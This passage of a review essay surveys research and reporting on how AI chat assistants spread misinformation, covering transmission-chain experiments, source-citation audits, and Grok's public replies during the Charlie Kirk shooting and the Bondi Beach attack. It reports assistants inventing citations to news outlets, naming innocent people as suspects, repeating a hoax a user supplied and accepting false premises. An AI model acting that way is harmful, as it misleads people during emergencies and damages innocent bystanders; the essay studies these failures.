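The differences in the first column run in the expected direction, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Guerra and colleagues could rule out an effect that doubled or halved the odds compared with the average for all three tones, but 56 voids are too few to detect or rule out a smaller one.

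However, skeptical questions drew significantly more warnings, and neutral questions drew significantly fewer. Skepticism therefore seems to help users more than the main result implies, since skeptical users received an unflagged falsehood in 15% of responses, compared with 25% for neutral users (last column). Even so, most of the falsehoods given to skeptical users had no warning. The benefit also seemed to vary by assistant. ChatGPT warned skeptical users in 7 of 13 cases, and Gemini did so in 5 of 17.

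*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) varied what the user already believed. The researchers put 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked to four assistants, covering health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local affairs. They posed each claim both as a fact-checker who wanted to know whether it was true and as a believer who wanted support for it. They then looked up the reliability ratings of the websites the assistants cited, excluding unrated sites.

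| Assistant | Unreliable sources, fact-checker | Unreliable sources, believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Users who believed the claim got slightly worse sources from three of the four assistants, but the margins of error overlap in every case. The topic mattered more than the user's stance. GPT-4o drew 4.6% of its sources from unreliable sites for claims about the war in Ukraine and 1.3% for claims about health.

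These percentages understate the problem for users because a single answer cites many sources. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited an average of 6, and 3.5% of its conversations included at least one such site.

Both studies found that a user's attitude makes little difference to what an assistant retrieves, even though they tested nearly opposite conditions. The claims Guerra and colleagues tested had no reliable coverage, while fact-checkers had already written about all the claims Vykopal and colleagues tested. Both ChatGPT models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. But these findings cover only the choice of sources. Vykopal and colleagues count a citation of a propaganda site the same way whether the assistant refutes the site or accepts what it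 says. The user's attitude could therefore still affect the answers, particularly when a user who believes a claim asks a question that contains a false premise.

### Anxious prompts and anxious models

Guerra and colleagues did not test an anxious tone, but they describe an earlier experiment by Gozzi and Fallucchi that tried to include fear. In it, a model judged whether one statement follows from another. It was right 76.3% of the time after a neutral prompt, 72.8% after a joyful one and 61.2% after a fearful one.

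The "fearful" prompt expresses no fear. It begins "Carefully analyse whether the hypothesis follows logically from the premise", whereas the joyful prompt begins "This is fun!" The prompts also phrase the question itself differently, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain the whole gap. The gap therefore doesn't establish that fear makes models less careful, the way extreme anxiety does to people in Rosnow's findings.

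A frightened prompt would not test Rosnow's theory, even if the fear were real, because the theory is about anxious people who pass on rumors partly to relieve their own anxiety. When a frightened resident asks an assistant about a dam, the assistant makes the claim, but the anxiety is the resident's. The resident's wording may well change the answer, perhaps because reassurance tended to follow frightened messages in the model's training text. But the model receives that wording as text, so the same words would have the same effect if a calm person had typed them.

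Walker and Beckerle could test anxiety in students because they could frighten some of them without changing the rumor. An equivalent experiment on a model would need an internal state that researchers can measure separately from the model's answers and increase without changing the question. Researchers would then have to show that whether the model repeats a claim depends less on the evidence as this state grows stronger. Ferrando and colleagues' method of strengthening features inside a model might make such an experiment possible. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a feature that responds to messages expressing fear may represent only that the message expresses fear.

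Anxiety can also affect how a user words a question. Someone who has heard that a dam has burst may ask why it burst instead of whether it did, repeat details of the story, and demand the latest news. Guerra and colleagues tried two versions of their neutral questions that resemble the last two habits. Planted content appeared in 65 of 168 responses when the question used more of the false story's vocabulary and in 57 when it asked the assistant to look for newer discussions, compared with 52 for the plain neutral question. These increases are modest, and the researchers report no significance test for them. Because the increases came from changes to the questions' content, a test of fear alone would have to keep the question identical and add only the expression of fear.

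## Retelling by people, by models and between the two

Experiments on a single assistant leave out exchange between people, which is central to Shibutani's explanation of rumors. Psychologists often study exchange with a transmission chain, in which each participant retells what the previous one produced. Researchers now run similar chains with language models, so they can compare how people and models change a story.

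### Three changes in a retold story

In the 1945 paper that presented their formula, Allport and Postman also described retelling experiments. One volunteer described a picture to a second, who could not see it, the second passed the description to a third, and so on. About 70% of the details were lost after five or six retellings, a process Allport and Postman called leveling. The remaining details became more prominent, which they called sharpening. The volunteers also changed the story to fit their expectations, which they called assimilation. One picture showed a white man on a subway train with a razor in his hand. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, a volunteer eventually said that a Black man was holding the razor.

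In one example from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, translated a news item from English into Thai and back 100 times.

| Round | The story in English |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver got a fine because slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. |
| 2 | A lorry driver got a fine because a stone slab fell off on a bend and damaged a car worth up to £50,000. |
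| 10 | A bus got a $50,000 fine because a large rock came off it on a bend and forced cars off the road. |
| 50 | A bus got $50,000 in compensation because a large rock hit it on a city road and caused an explosion. |
| 100 | A small car got $50,000 in compensation because a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. |

The driver and the bend drop out, which is leveling. The figure of 50,000 remains in every round and becomes more prominent, as in sharpening, although its meaning changes from the value of a car to a fine. By round 50, the fine has become compensation and the vehicle that lost its load has become the victim, which makes the story coherent again. This looks like assimilation, but a model can also confuse who hit whom by misreading a Thai sentence, without any expectation about traffic accidents. The explosion is an addition. Allport and Postman's terms describe the changes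 well, but this doesn't show that people and models make them for the same reasons.

### Questions and checks that laboratory chains rule out

Allport and Postman acknowledged that their volunteers, unlike people in ordinary life, could not question the person who told them the story. In a flood, someone who hears that a dam has cracked can ask who saw it, call another neighbor or go and look. The American soldiers whose rumors Caplow studied had similar ways to check what they heard, and most of their rumors did not become distorted. A laboratory chain shows how a story changes as it passes through one person's memory at a time, which is only part of what happens in a crisis.

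Comparing notes between chains of retelling can preserve many more details. Suppose each retelling loses 20% of the details at random. After six retellings, about 26% remain (0.8⁶). If two separate chains carry the same story and their members compare notes after each retelling, a detail disappears only when both chains lose it at the same step, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). After six retellings, about 78% of the details remain (0.96⁶).

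Comparing notes helps much less when the errors are not random. If two tellers share a prejudice about who carries razors, they may make the same change and take their agreement as confirmation. Laboratory chains also leave out fear and hostility, which could make real rumors less accurate than laboratory ones. The criticism therefore does not prove that rumors are usually accurate outside the laboratory.

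### Chains of language models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested an early version of ChatGPT on texts from five experiments with people. ChatGPT summarized each text, then summarized its own summary, for three steps in all. It tended to keep the same kinds of content as people had, including gender stereotypes, bad news, social information and threats. For example, it kept warnings that a running shoe could cause injuries and dropped neutral remarks about the product. Ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag either to help her or to steal it, mostly became negative, as they had with people.

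People's biases probably have different causes from ChatGPT's. People may notice, remember or choose to repeat some things more than others, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute ChatGPT's biases to its training text. ChatGPT favored details that fit the stereotype from the first step, whereas people in the original stereotype experiment at first retained more of the details that contradicted it and only later favored those that fit.

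Most of the change in ChatGPT's stories came at the first step, as it had with people, and later versions were nearly stable. But ChatGPT had instructions to shorten the story, so some leveling was certain.

In much longer chains, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that texts drift toward what they call attractors. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models, starting from 20 texts by people. At each step, the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a line to each property:

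value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves any starting value toward a fixed value, I/(1 − s). The strength of the pull is 1 − |s|. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, the fixed value is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 rises to 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.34 after 100. A cheerful one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then to about 0.56 after the same numbers of steps.

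The texts converged more when the instructions were looser, most when the models had to continue the text and least when they had to rephrase it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero.

The chains converged without any contact between them. Shibutani expected versions of a rumor to converge as people discuss them, but separate copies of one model can also drift toward the same tone without discussion. Perez and colleagues did not measure truth, though, and a text can become stable while its claims remain false.

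Mohamed and colleagues measured factual accuracy as the share of a text's claims that the original supported. Accuracy fell gradually when a model repeatedly translated a text from English into French and back, and much faster with Thai. In chains that combined at least two other languages and two or three small models, each round included at least three translations. After ten rounds, or at least 30 translations, the original supported only about 5% to 8% of the claims.

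Models preserved more of the facts when they were given stricter translation instructions or run at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In a French chain, accuracy fell for two rounds and then held steady at a temperature close to zero, but it kept falling at a temperature of 1. The low-temperature result suggests that distortion can stop early, although Mohamed and colleagues call it unavoidable. Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so today's leading assistants might lose fewer facts.

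Instructions also affected the 15-agent chain from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, in which messages had grown longer. The original instructions told each agent to pass the message on as accurately as possible. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of social simulations with language models, describes a rerun without that instruction, in which the message's meaning drifted from the original significantly faster.

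The rerun found no significant difference between agents with no accuracy instruction and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the two groups may still have behaved differently. The estimated difference between them was 0.044, compared with 0.011 for the effect of the accuracy instruction, though the larger estimate was much less precise.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also objects that agents in such chains only paraphrase. A person in Allport and Postman's experiment had to remember a story before telling it, but a model has the full text available while it rewrites, so poor memory doesn't explain the details it loses.

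### When later models correct earlier ones

Errors can also shrink along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims, using a list of reference facts and a language model as judge. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

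The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. Later models corrected 35% of the claims and weakened the errors in another 19%. They left errors in place in 21% of cases and made them worse in 7%. They also deleted 11% of the claims, and in 4% of cases they wrongly changed or removed true ones. These losses help explain why factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

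The fall in the main score is hard to interpret because each model apparently had a fixed place in the chain. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first answers, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for third answers. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 whether or not it has earlier answers to work from.

A further test that varied the order of the models gives better evidence. GPT-5.3 made fewer unsupported claims when it answered last, with two earlier answers to work from, than when it answered first. Its score was 0.33 to 0.34 when last and about 0.42 when first, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.79. Jamshidi and colleagues also planned to test longer chains and chains with planted errors, but they report no results for them.

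Mohamed and colleagues' models received only the latest version of a text, so they could not restore a fact once it had disappeared. Jamshidi and colleagues' models, by contrast, received the question again each time and had probably learned about vaccines and the Roman Empire in training, so they could compare an earlier answer with what they had learned. In a breaking crisis, such as a flood that began that morning, models would have no such knowledge of the event. Without new evidence, a second model could make the first model's answer more cautious but could not correct it.

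Models may also adopt one another's errors, although researchers' instructions can exaggerate this. *The PIMMUR Principles* reran a simulation in which two agents started with a false news story and discussed it with others. With the original instructions, which told agents to favor information that matched their existing beliefs, 56% of the agents ended up believing the story, compared with 33% when the researchers removed that line.

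A rerun of an experiment on following the crowd supports the same conclusion. In the original, models saw how many others had chosen each answer to a question, while in the rerun they had to learn the others' opinions through a discussion. Models that saw only the tally had about 1.5 times the odds of changing their answers compared with those in the discussion. This contrasts with Shibutani's view that discussion puts pressure on the last doubters. Experiments that simulate a crowd by listing its answers, including the one in which GPT-4 nearly always followed the group on unanswerable questions, may therefore overstate how readily models conform.

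### How opinions become facts

A claim can change in a single retelling if the reteller leaves out who made it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this when they tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on work a reporter might do. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers. They asked five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents, though ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

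Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents. Hallucinations also clustered, averaging four per faulty Gemini answer. These rates are rough because the sample is small and one researcher did all the coding.

Some errors were inventions, including several false quotations. More often, the tools overinterpreted real documents. They described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated this. They also turned opinions into general statements. They presented a senator's view at a hearing as an undisputed fact about TikTok's dangers, and repeated worries that a news article had attributed to a source as their own claims. Sometimes a tool wrote that something "is seen as" true without saying who saw it that way.

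When a model repeats a source's claim but drops its uncertainty, the error falls between a confabulation and a relayed falsehood. For example, a news report may state that a resident thinks a dam's wall has cracked, and an assistant may then answer that the wall has cracked. The assistant took the claim from the report but added the certainty. If the wall is sound, the report is still accurate, because the resident did think it had cracked.

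Rumors lose the same kind of detail. During the Sydney siege, for example, later tweets about explosives had far fewer phrases that attributed the claim to someone else or hedged it. Leveling might explain part of this, since a source's name is an easy detail to drop.

The processes also differ in other ways. The doubt about the explosives faded over hours as many people joined in, and later writers may have been more confident because they had met the claim so often. Hagar and colleagues' tools lost the source in one step, while working from supplied documents. People may also credit someone else to protect themselves from blame, and they lose that protection when they drop the source. A tool has no such reputation to protect, so developers who want it to name sources have to build that in. NotebookLM's lower error rate suggests that citations may help, but NotebookLM also differs from the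 other tools in other ways.

Losing the source does practical harm even when the claim is true. A reader who knows a claim came from one resident can look for a second witness or ask how close the resident was to the dam. If the answer doesn't mention the resident, the reader cannot make these checks.

### The user and the assistant as a pair

The user can also contribute to an error, for instance by asking why a dam burst when the dam is intact. If the assistant suggests a reason, it accepts the false premise, and the user can then share the answer as if it were independent evidence for their own assumption.

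Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, tested the first part of this sequence with questions about things that did not exist. When asked about a nonexistent AI & Democracy Summit in Brussels in April 2025, Gemini described the summit and listed its outcomes. It also cited credible sources, but they covered the summit's supposed topics, not the event. Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, falsely claimed that UNESCO had adopted a charter on AI education in May 2025.

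The study also examined how people judge such answers. One member of the team put the questions to the chatbots, and three others graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The graders tended to reward long answers and large numbers of references, even when the references were poor. They also disagreed widely. For relevance, the three graders gave one answer about a train journey the lowest, middle and highest scores.

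Oliveira and colleagues conclude that chatbots and people construct errors together. Their strongest example is another answer about the UNESCO charter. Gemini correctly stated that the charter did not exist, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers call the list speculative and point out that no grader reported it. But the graders may have thought the clear denial made the answer good enough, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that Gemini misled them.

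The graders also never talked with the chatbots, so they could not have influenced the answers. The study shows separately that a question can lead a chatbot to give a false account and that readers can miss faults in a fluent one. It did not track any one user from holding a mistaken belief to asking about it, getting an answer and posting that answer. People have reposted chatbots' answers during attacks, but those reposts do not show how often the users' own questions had introduced the error.

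Assistants do not always accept the user's premise. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, questions that took a conspiracy for granted were the least likely to bring up planted falsehoods. The Brussels question was different because a conference on AI and democracy is ordinary, and the question gave a reader no reason to be suspicious. In a crisis, a false premise about a closed bridge or a burst dam would usually sound just as ordinary.

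On social media, any reader can object to a leading question, including someone who saw the event. In a private conversation with an assistant, nobody else can see the question. If the assistant accepts the premise, other people can object only after the user shares the answer, which may no longer show what the user asked.

### Collective sensemaking or copying

In collective sensemaking, participants can add evidence or interpretations about an unclear event and change one another's minds, as Caplow's soldiers could. Most of the chain experiments, with people or models, do not allow this. The story is complete at the start, and each participant can only pass on a version of it. Participants may interpret the story as they retell it, as Allport and Postman's volunteers did with the razor, but nobody learns anything new about the event. Both these retellings and the answers in Hagar and colleagues'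 study are copying with changes, since each tool in that study drew on documents by other people and added no evidence of its own.

Jamshidi and colleagues' chains come closer because later models could use what they had learned in training to correct earlier answers. But each model could influence only those after it. The subjects were also well documented, so the task was more like editing an encyclopedia article than working out what was happening. The discussion in *The PIMMUR Principles* allowed influence in both directions, but it was about a multiple-choice question rather than an event.

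A user and an assistant can pass on an assumption or combine evidence. A resident who asks why the dam burst and forwards the answer to neighbors may only be passing on their own assumption that it burst, with an explanation added. If a resident reports that the water in the street is rising, gets a recent gauge reading from the assistant and changes their mind about the dam, they have combined two pieces of evidence. This is a small case of sensemaking, and it becomes fully collective when the neighbors can see both pieces of evidence and add their own.

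## Assistants observed during breaking news

Most of an assistant's mistakes happen in private conversations. On the social network X, however, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok in a post and get a public reply, so reporters could collect its replies during two attacks in late 2025 and compare them with what officials and news outlets had already published.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on September 10, 2025. Reliable sources could confirm Kirk's death the same day, but they could not identify the shooter for more than a day. Abels, Tuquero and Briceño reported in *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (2025) that by late afternoon on September 11, the authorities had detained and released two people and the FBI had published pictures of a "person of interest", but they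 had no shooter in custody and had released no name. The governor of Utah named a suspect on the morning of September 12. Assistants gave false answers both about whether Kirk was dead and about who had shot him.

One person wrongly named as a suspect was a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the time. A post on X with more than 992,000 views named the banker and credited Fox News. According to The New York Times, the rumor may have started with an account that impersonated a Fox affiliate. According to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025), when users asked Grok about the claim, it replied that "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" supported it, but none of the three had reported the claim.

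Grok's reply repeated a false name from the rumor. It probably also took the attribution to Fox News from the rumor, which already included it. The post that Abels and colleagues quote does not mention CNN or The New York Times, so Grok may have invented the reports it attributed to them. The tools that Hagar and colleagues studied made claims look firmer by omitting the source, whereas Grok cited better sources than this claim had.

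CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the official announcement. Grok eventually posted that the identification was wrong, but posts with the wrong person's name and face were already circulating. On Thursday evening, Google's AI Overview wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for. The statement had disappeared by Friday morning. Google said its system might have misinterpreted web pages or missed some context. Articles about the shooting probably mentioned both the questioner and the search for a suspect, so the system may have wrongly connected the two facts.

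On September 11, the X account of the search assistant Perplexity posted that Kirk was still alive. Grok's replies to users described the video of the shooting as satire with added effects, and CBS News counted a dozen Grok posts that day saying Kirk was alive. Futurism reported that Grok's replies at one point agreed with the official statements about the death, then denied it again.

Official statements and news reports were available, so a shortage of information cannot explain these answers. The models' training text may be part of the reason, because it dated from before the shooting and described a living man. A reply that ignored fresh search results would probably do the same. Conspiracy-minded accounts were also claiming that the video was fake. S. Shyam Sundar, a Penn State professor, suggested to CBS News that a chatbot might pick up such doubts if enough posts expressed them.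 The answers were confabulations from outdated knowledge if they came from the training text, and relayed falsehoods if they came from the posts.

People shared and cited the assistants' output. Grok produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs, and a county sheriff's office in Utah reposted one before warning that AI had distorted the face and clothing. Pro-Kremlin sources cited a Google AI summary as proof of their claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies. NewsGuard searched the list and did not find Kirk's name.

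### The Bondi Beach attack

On Sunday, December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A video showed a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of them. A website then credited a 43-year-old IT professional called "Edward Crabtree", who did not exist. Atkinson (2025) reports in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* that someone had registered the site on the day of the attack. The site's article included an invented hospital interview and gave the wrong day for the shooting.

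The table combines the police's starting time with the sequence in Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 6:40 p.m. | The attack begins. |
| 9:46 p.m. | The Crabtree article is on X by this time. |
| Monday, 12:20 a.m. | An analyst at an Australian think tank posts that the story is AI-generated disinformation. |
| 12:25 a.m. | Grok names Crabtree as the hero for the first time. |
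| The next hour or so | Grok repeats the claim to several people, then wavers between the two names, then calls the Crabtree story fake. |
| 4:00 a.m. | Grok still names Crabtree in some replies. |

Information Age reports that when a user asked for the hero's real name, Grok first answered correctly that it was Ahmed. A second user then gave Grok the contents of the hoax article, and Grok repeated them, including an invented hospital visit by the prime minister. This was a clear case of a relayed falsehood. The right name, the wrong name and a warning about the wrong name were all online by 12:25 a.m., so there was no data void. The situation was closer to another kind of ambiguity that Allport and Postman describe, in which reports conflict. The two reports differed greatly in credibility, however, since one came from a site that was less than a day old.

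Users repeatedly corrected Grok, and its replies gradually improved. Caplow's soldiers also made their rumors more accurate by correcting one another, but a soldier who learned that a story was false usually remembered it. Grok's return to error at 4 a.m. suggests that a correction in one thread did not reliably carry over to the next.

Grok's other errors about the attack look more like confabulation. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) describes three of them. Grok identified the video of al-Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and footage of the attack as footage of a cyclone. It also said a picture of al-Ahmed showed an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and cited CNN among its sources. None of the news reports traces these claims to an earlier rumor. The claims are unrelated, as one would expect of separate guesses. The Crabtree replies,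 by contrast, gave the same name, age and profession because they shared a source.

Some users asked Grok about Crabtree to win an argument. One replied to a viral post about al-Ahmed, saying the hero's name was really Crabtree, then tagged Grok and asked who Edward Crabtree was. The question contained the false premise, and the public reply looked like independent confirmation. Others claimed that an injured survivor was an actor and, as support, shared a reply in which Grok called a genuine photograph of the survivor "staged" or "fake". Startup Daily's article nevertheless concludes that Grok's false replies probably did not travel far and mostly reinforced what people already believed. According to Indicator, prominent accounts were also spreading false claims about al-Ahmed's background. xAI, which makes Grok, answered reporters' requests for comment with an automatic reply reading "Legacy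 Media Lies".

### Questions about the same day's news

Reporters collected these posts because they were wrong, so the two cases cannot show how often assistants are right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) measured accuracy on ordinary news. Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, the researchers collected articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the articles into 150 multiple-choice questions a day about details such as dates, figures and quotations. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, typically within 24 hours of the articles' publication.

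The chatbots did well. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. All of these models are now out of date. The multiple-choice format helped them. In a one-day check, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Turning off search had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points.

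Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, and all three agreed on 54.5% of them. In 38.8% of the errors, the search had found too little relevant material or none. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had found a page on the right topic with different details. One Hindi article, for example, gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. A chatbot that accurately repeated the English sources got the article's figure wrong.

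The chatbot did not invent the figure about the sailors, and the figure may be correct for a different year or a different definition of a sailor. Errors like this are neither confabulations nor relayed falsehoods. A similar error during a flood would be reporting a correct water level from the wrong gauge.

The results for Hindi show that an assistant can lack information that is readily available to people. Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. The BBC had published every answer in Hindi, but the chatbots' searches often led to English pages, and English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions. Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions, which points to a shared weakness in search rather than separate guesses. The study may exaggerate the gap because the researchers sent every question from the United States,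 which may have favored English results, and because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news, which the chatbots found harder in every language.

The study provides little evidence about confabulation because the standard questions offered five answers and no way to abstain. A chatbot that found nothing had to pick an option or lose the point, so the results don't show whether it would otherwise have admitted ignorance or made something up.

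Suzgun and colleagues also altered one fact in each of 100 English questions. One question asked what percentage of a policy plan the White House had carried out, according to the Heritage Foundation. The article gave 53% but credited a different organization. These questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", which the researchers counted as correct. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. The table also shows how often each model noticed the false premise. The score for Gemini 3 Pro is calculated from its reported 15-point gap to Grok 4.

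| Model | Flagged the false premise | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet often detected a problem but still chose a false option. Nguyen and colleagues found that much smaller models also detected problems internally without acting on them. Users might still have benefited from Claude's warning if they had seen it. GPT-5 usually gave no warning and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

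These scores don't measure how often people get false answers in daily use. A language model wrote the altered questions to be subtly misleading, and they covered only four days of English-language news. Suzgun and colleagues describe them as suggestive probes of how robust the models are.

### Asking again after a correction

Every question in the BBC study already had a published answer, because the researchers started from the articles. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their own answer, and again afterward.

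In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. ChatGPT, for example, matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage of a burning building in Tel Aviv, and supplied a street name, an Israeli news outlet and a date in October 2024. Grok identified the same video as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Grok also labelled a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan as real, while one Gemini model identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale.

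Nobody can compute an error rate from this trial, because Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked. The number 39 matches the number of entries in the published list, 33 from before publication and 6 from after, but many entries cover more than one model. The 33 earlier entries add up to about 60 faulty answers, which would be 20% of 300 answers but only 2% of 3,000.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the trial used out-of-date Gemini models through a similar channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. X did not reply.

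OpenAI's point about links matters a great deal, because 27 of the 33 earlier entries concern a picture or a video. If a model could not open the picture or video, its answer was a guess, and the three answers about Wigan look like such guesses. Google's retest is less convincing, because Google ran it after Full Fact had asked for comment. The fact checks were online by then, so the retest does not show what the website would have produced before they were published.

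The repeated questions come close to a natural experiment on missing information, because a reliable article appears between two attempts at the same question. After the fact checks on a fake picture of an airplane window and a mislabeled campaign video, every model that had been wrong answered correctly. Grok cited Full Fact's article when correcting itself about a fake image of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model did the same for a false story that the British commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim members of Parliament. Other answers still contained errors. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake picture of Earth from a Moon mission as real. Grok dropped a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

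Some models cited the new articles, so these probably caused at least some of the corrections. But other outlets may have covered the same stories in the meantime, and a model can answer the same question differently by chance. Full Fact could separate these effects by asking each question several times both before and after publication, and by not publishing articles about some claims for comparison, though few fact-checkers would want to withhold a correction for that purpose.

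### Why audits report such different rates

NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, has tested leading chatbots regularly since 2024. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to refuse or cite the date their training ended now search the web, and sometimes repeat false claims they find there.

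The choice of months makes the trend look steadier than it was. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that 90 of 300 answers (30%) were false in the monitor's first edition. The rate was about 40% in NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and 20% in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), then rose to 35% in August. The debunked share for each of the two Augusts is 100% minus the sum of the other columns.

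| Edition | False claim repeated | No answer | False claim debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported a false-claim rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. Each edition uses only ten false claims, so a few unusually hard or easy ones can shift the result.

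Refusals declined more steadily than false answers rose, and the decline had both benefits and drawbacks. Between the two Augusts, false answers rose by 17 percentage points and debunks by 14. If each debunk adds one point and each false answer subtracts one, the chatbots' score barely changed, from 51 − 18 = 33 to 65 − 35 = 30. If each false answer subtracts three points, which suits a crisis better, the score fell from −3 to −40. The chatbots also became slightly less reliable when they did answer. In August 2024, 26% of their answers were false (18 of every 69), compared with 35% a year later.

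Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Russian disinformation from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. They were responding to an earlier NewsGuard report, which had found that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network of Russian websites in 33% of answers. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

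Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions are worded. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three versions of each question. A neutral user asks whether the claim is true, a second user assumes that it is, and a "malign actor" wants help producing misinformation. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports that NewsGuard found error rates for one chatbot, Le Chat, of about 10% for neutral questions, 60% for leading ones and 80% for malign ones. The average, 50%, is about five times the rate a neutral user would have seen.

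NewsGuard defends its mixture of prompts by pointing out that some users have agendas, and the Bondi case supports that argument for leading questions. But a propagandist who asks for a false article and receives one has not been misled, so the malign prompts do not measure whether assistants confabulate or relay falsehoods to people looking for facts.

Different scoring rules add to the gap. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. An assistant that wrote "unconfirmed reports say the dam has burst" about an intact dam could therefore fail one audit and pass the other. Neither rule is obviously right, since the value of a caveat depends on whether the reader notices it.

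### Which questions lead to bad sources

Alyukov and colleagues also found that the chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%). Only 4 of those answers used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds treated the claim as unverified or tied it to disinformation, and a third presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

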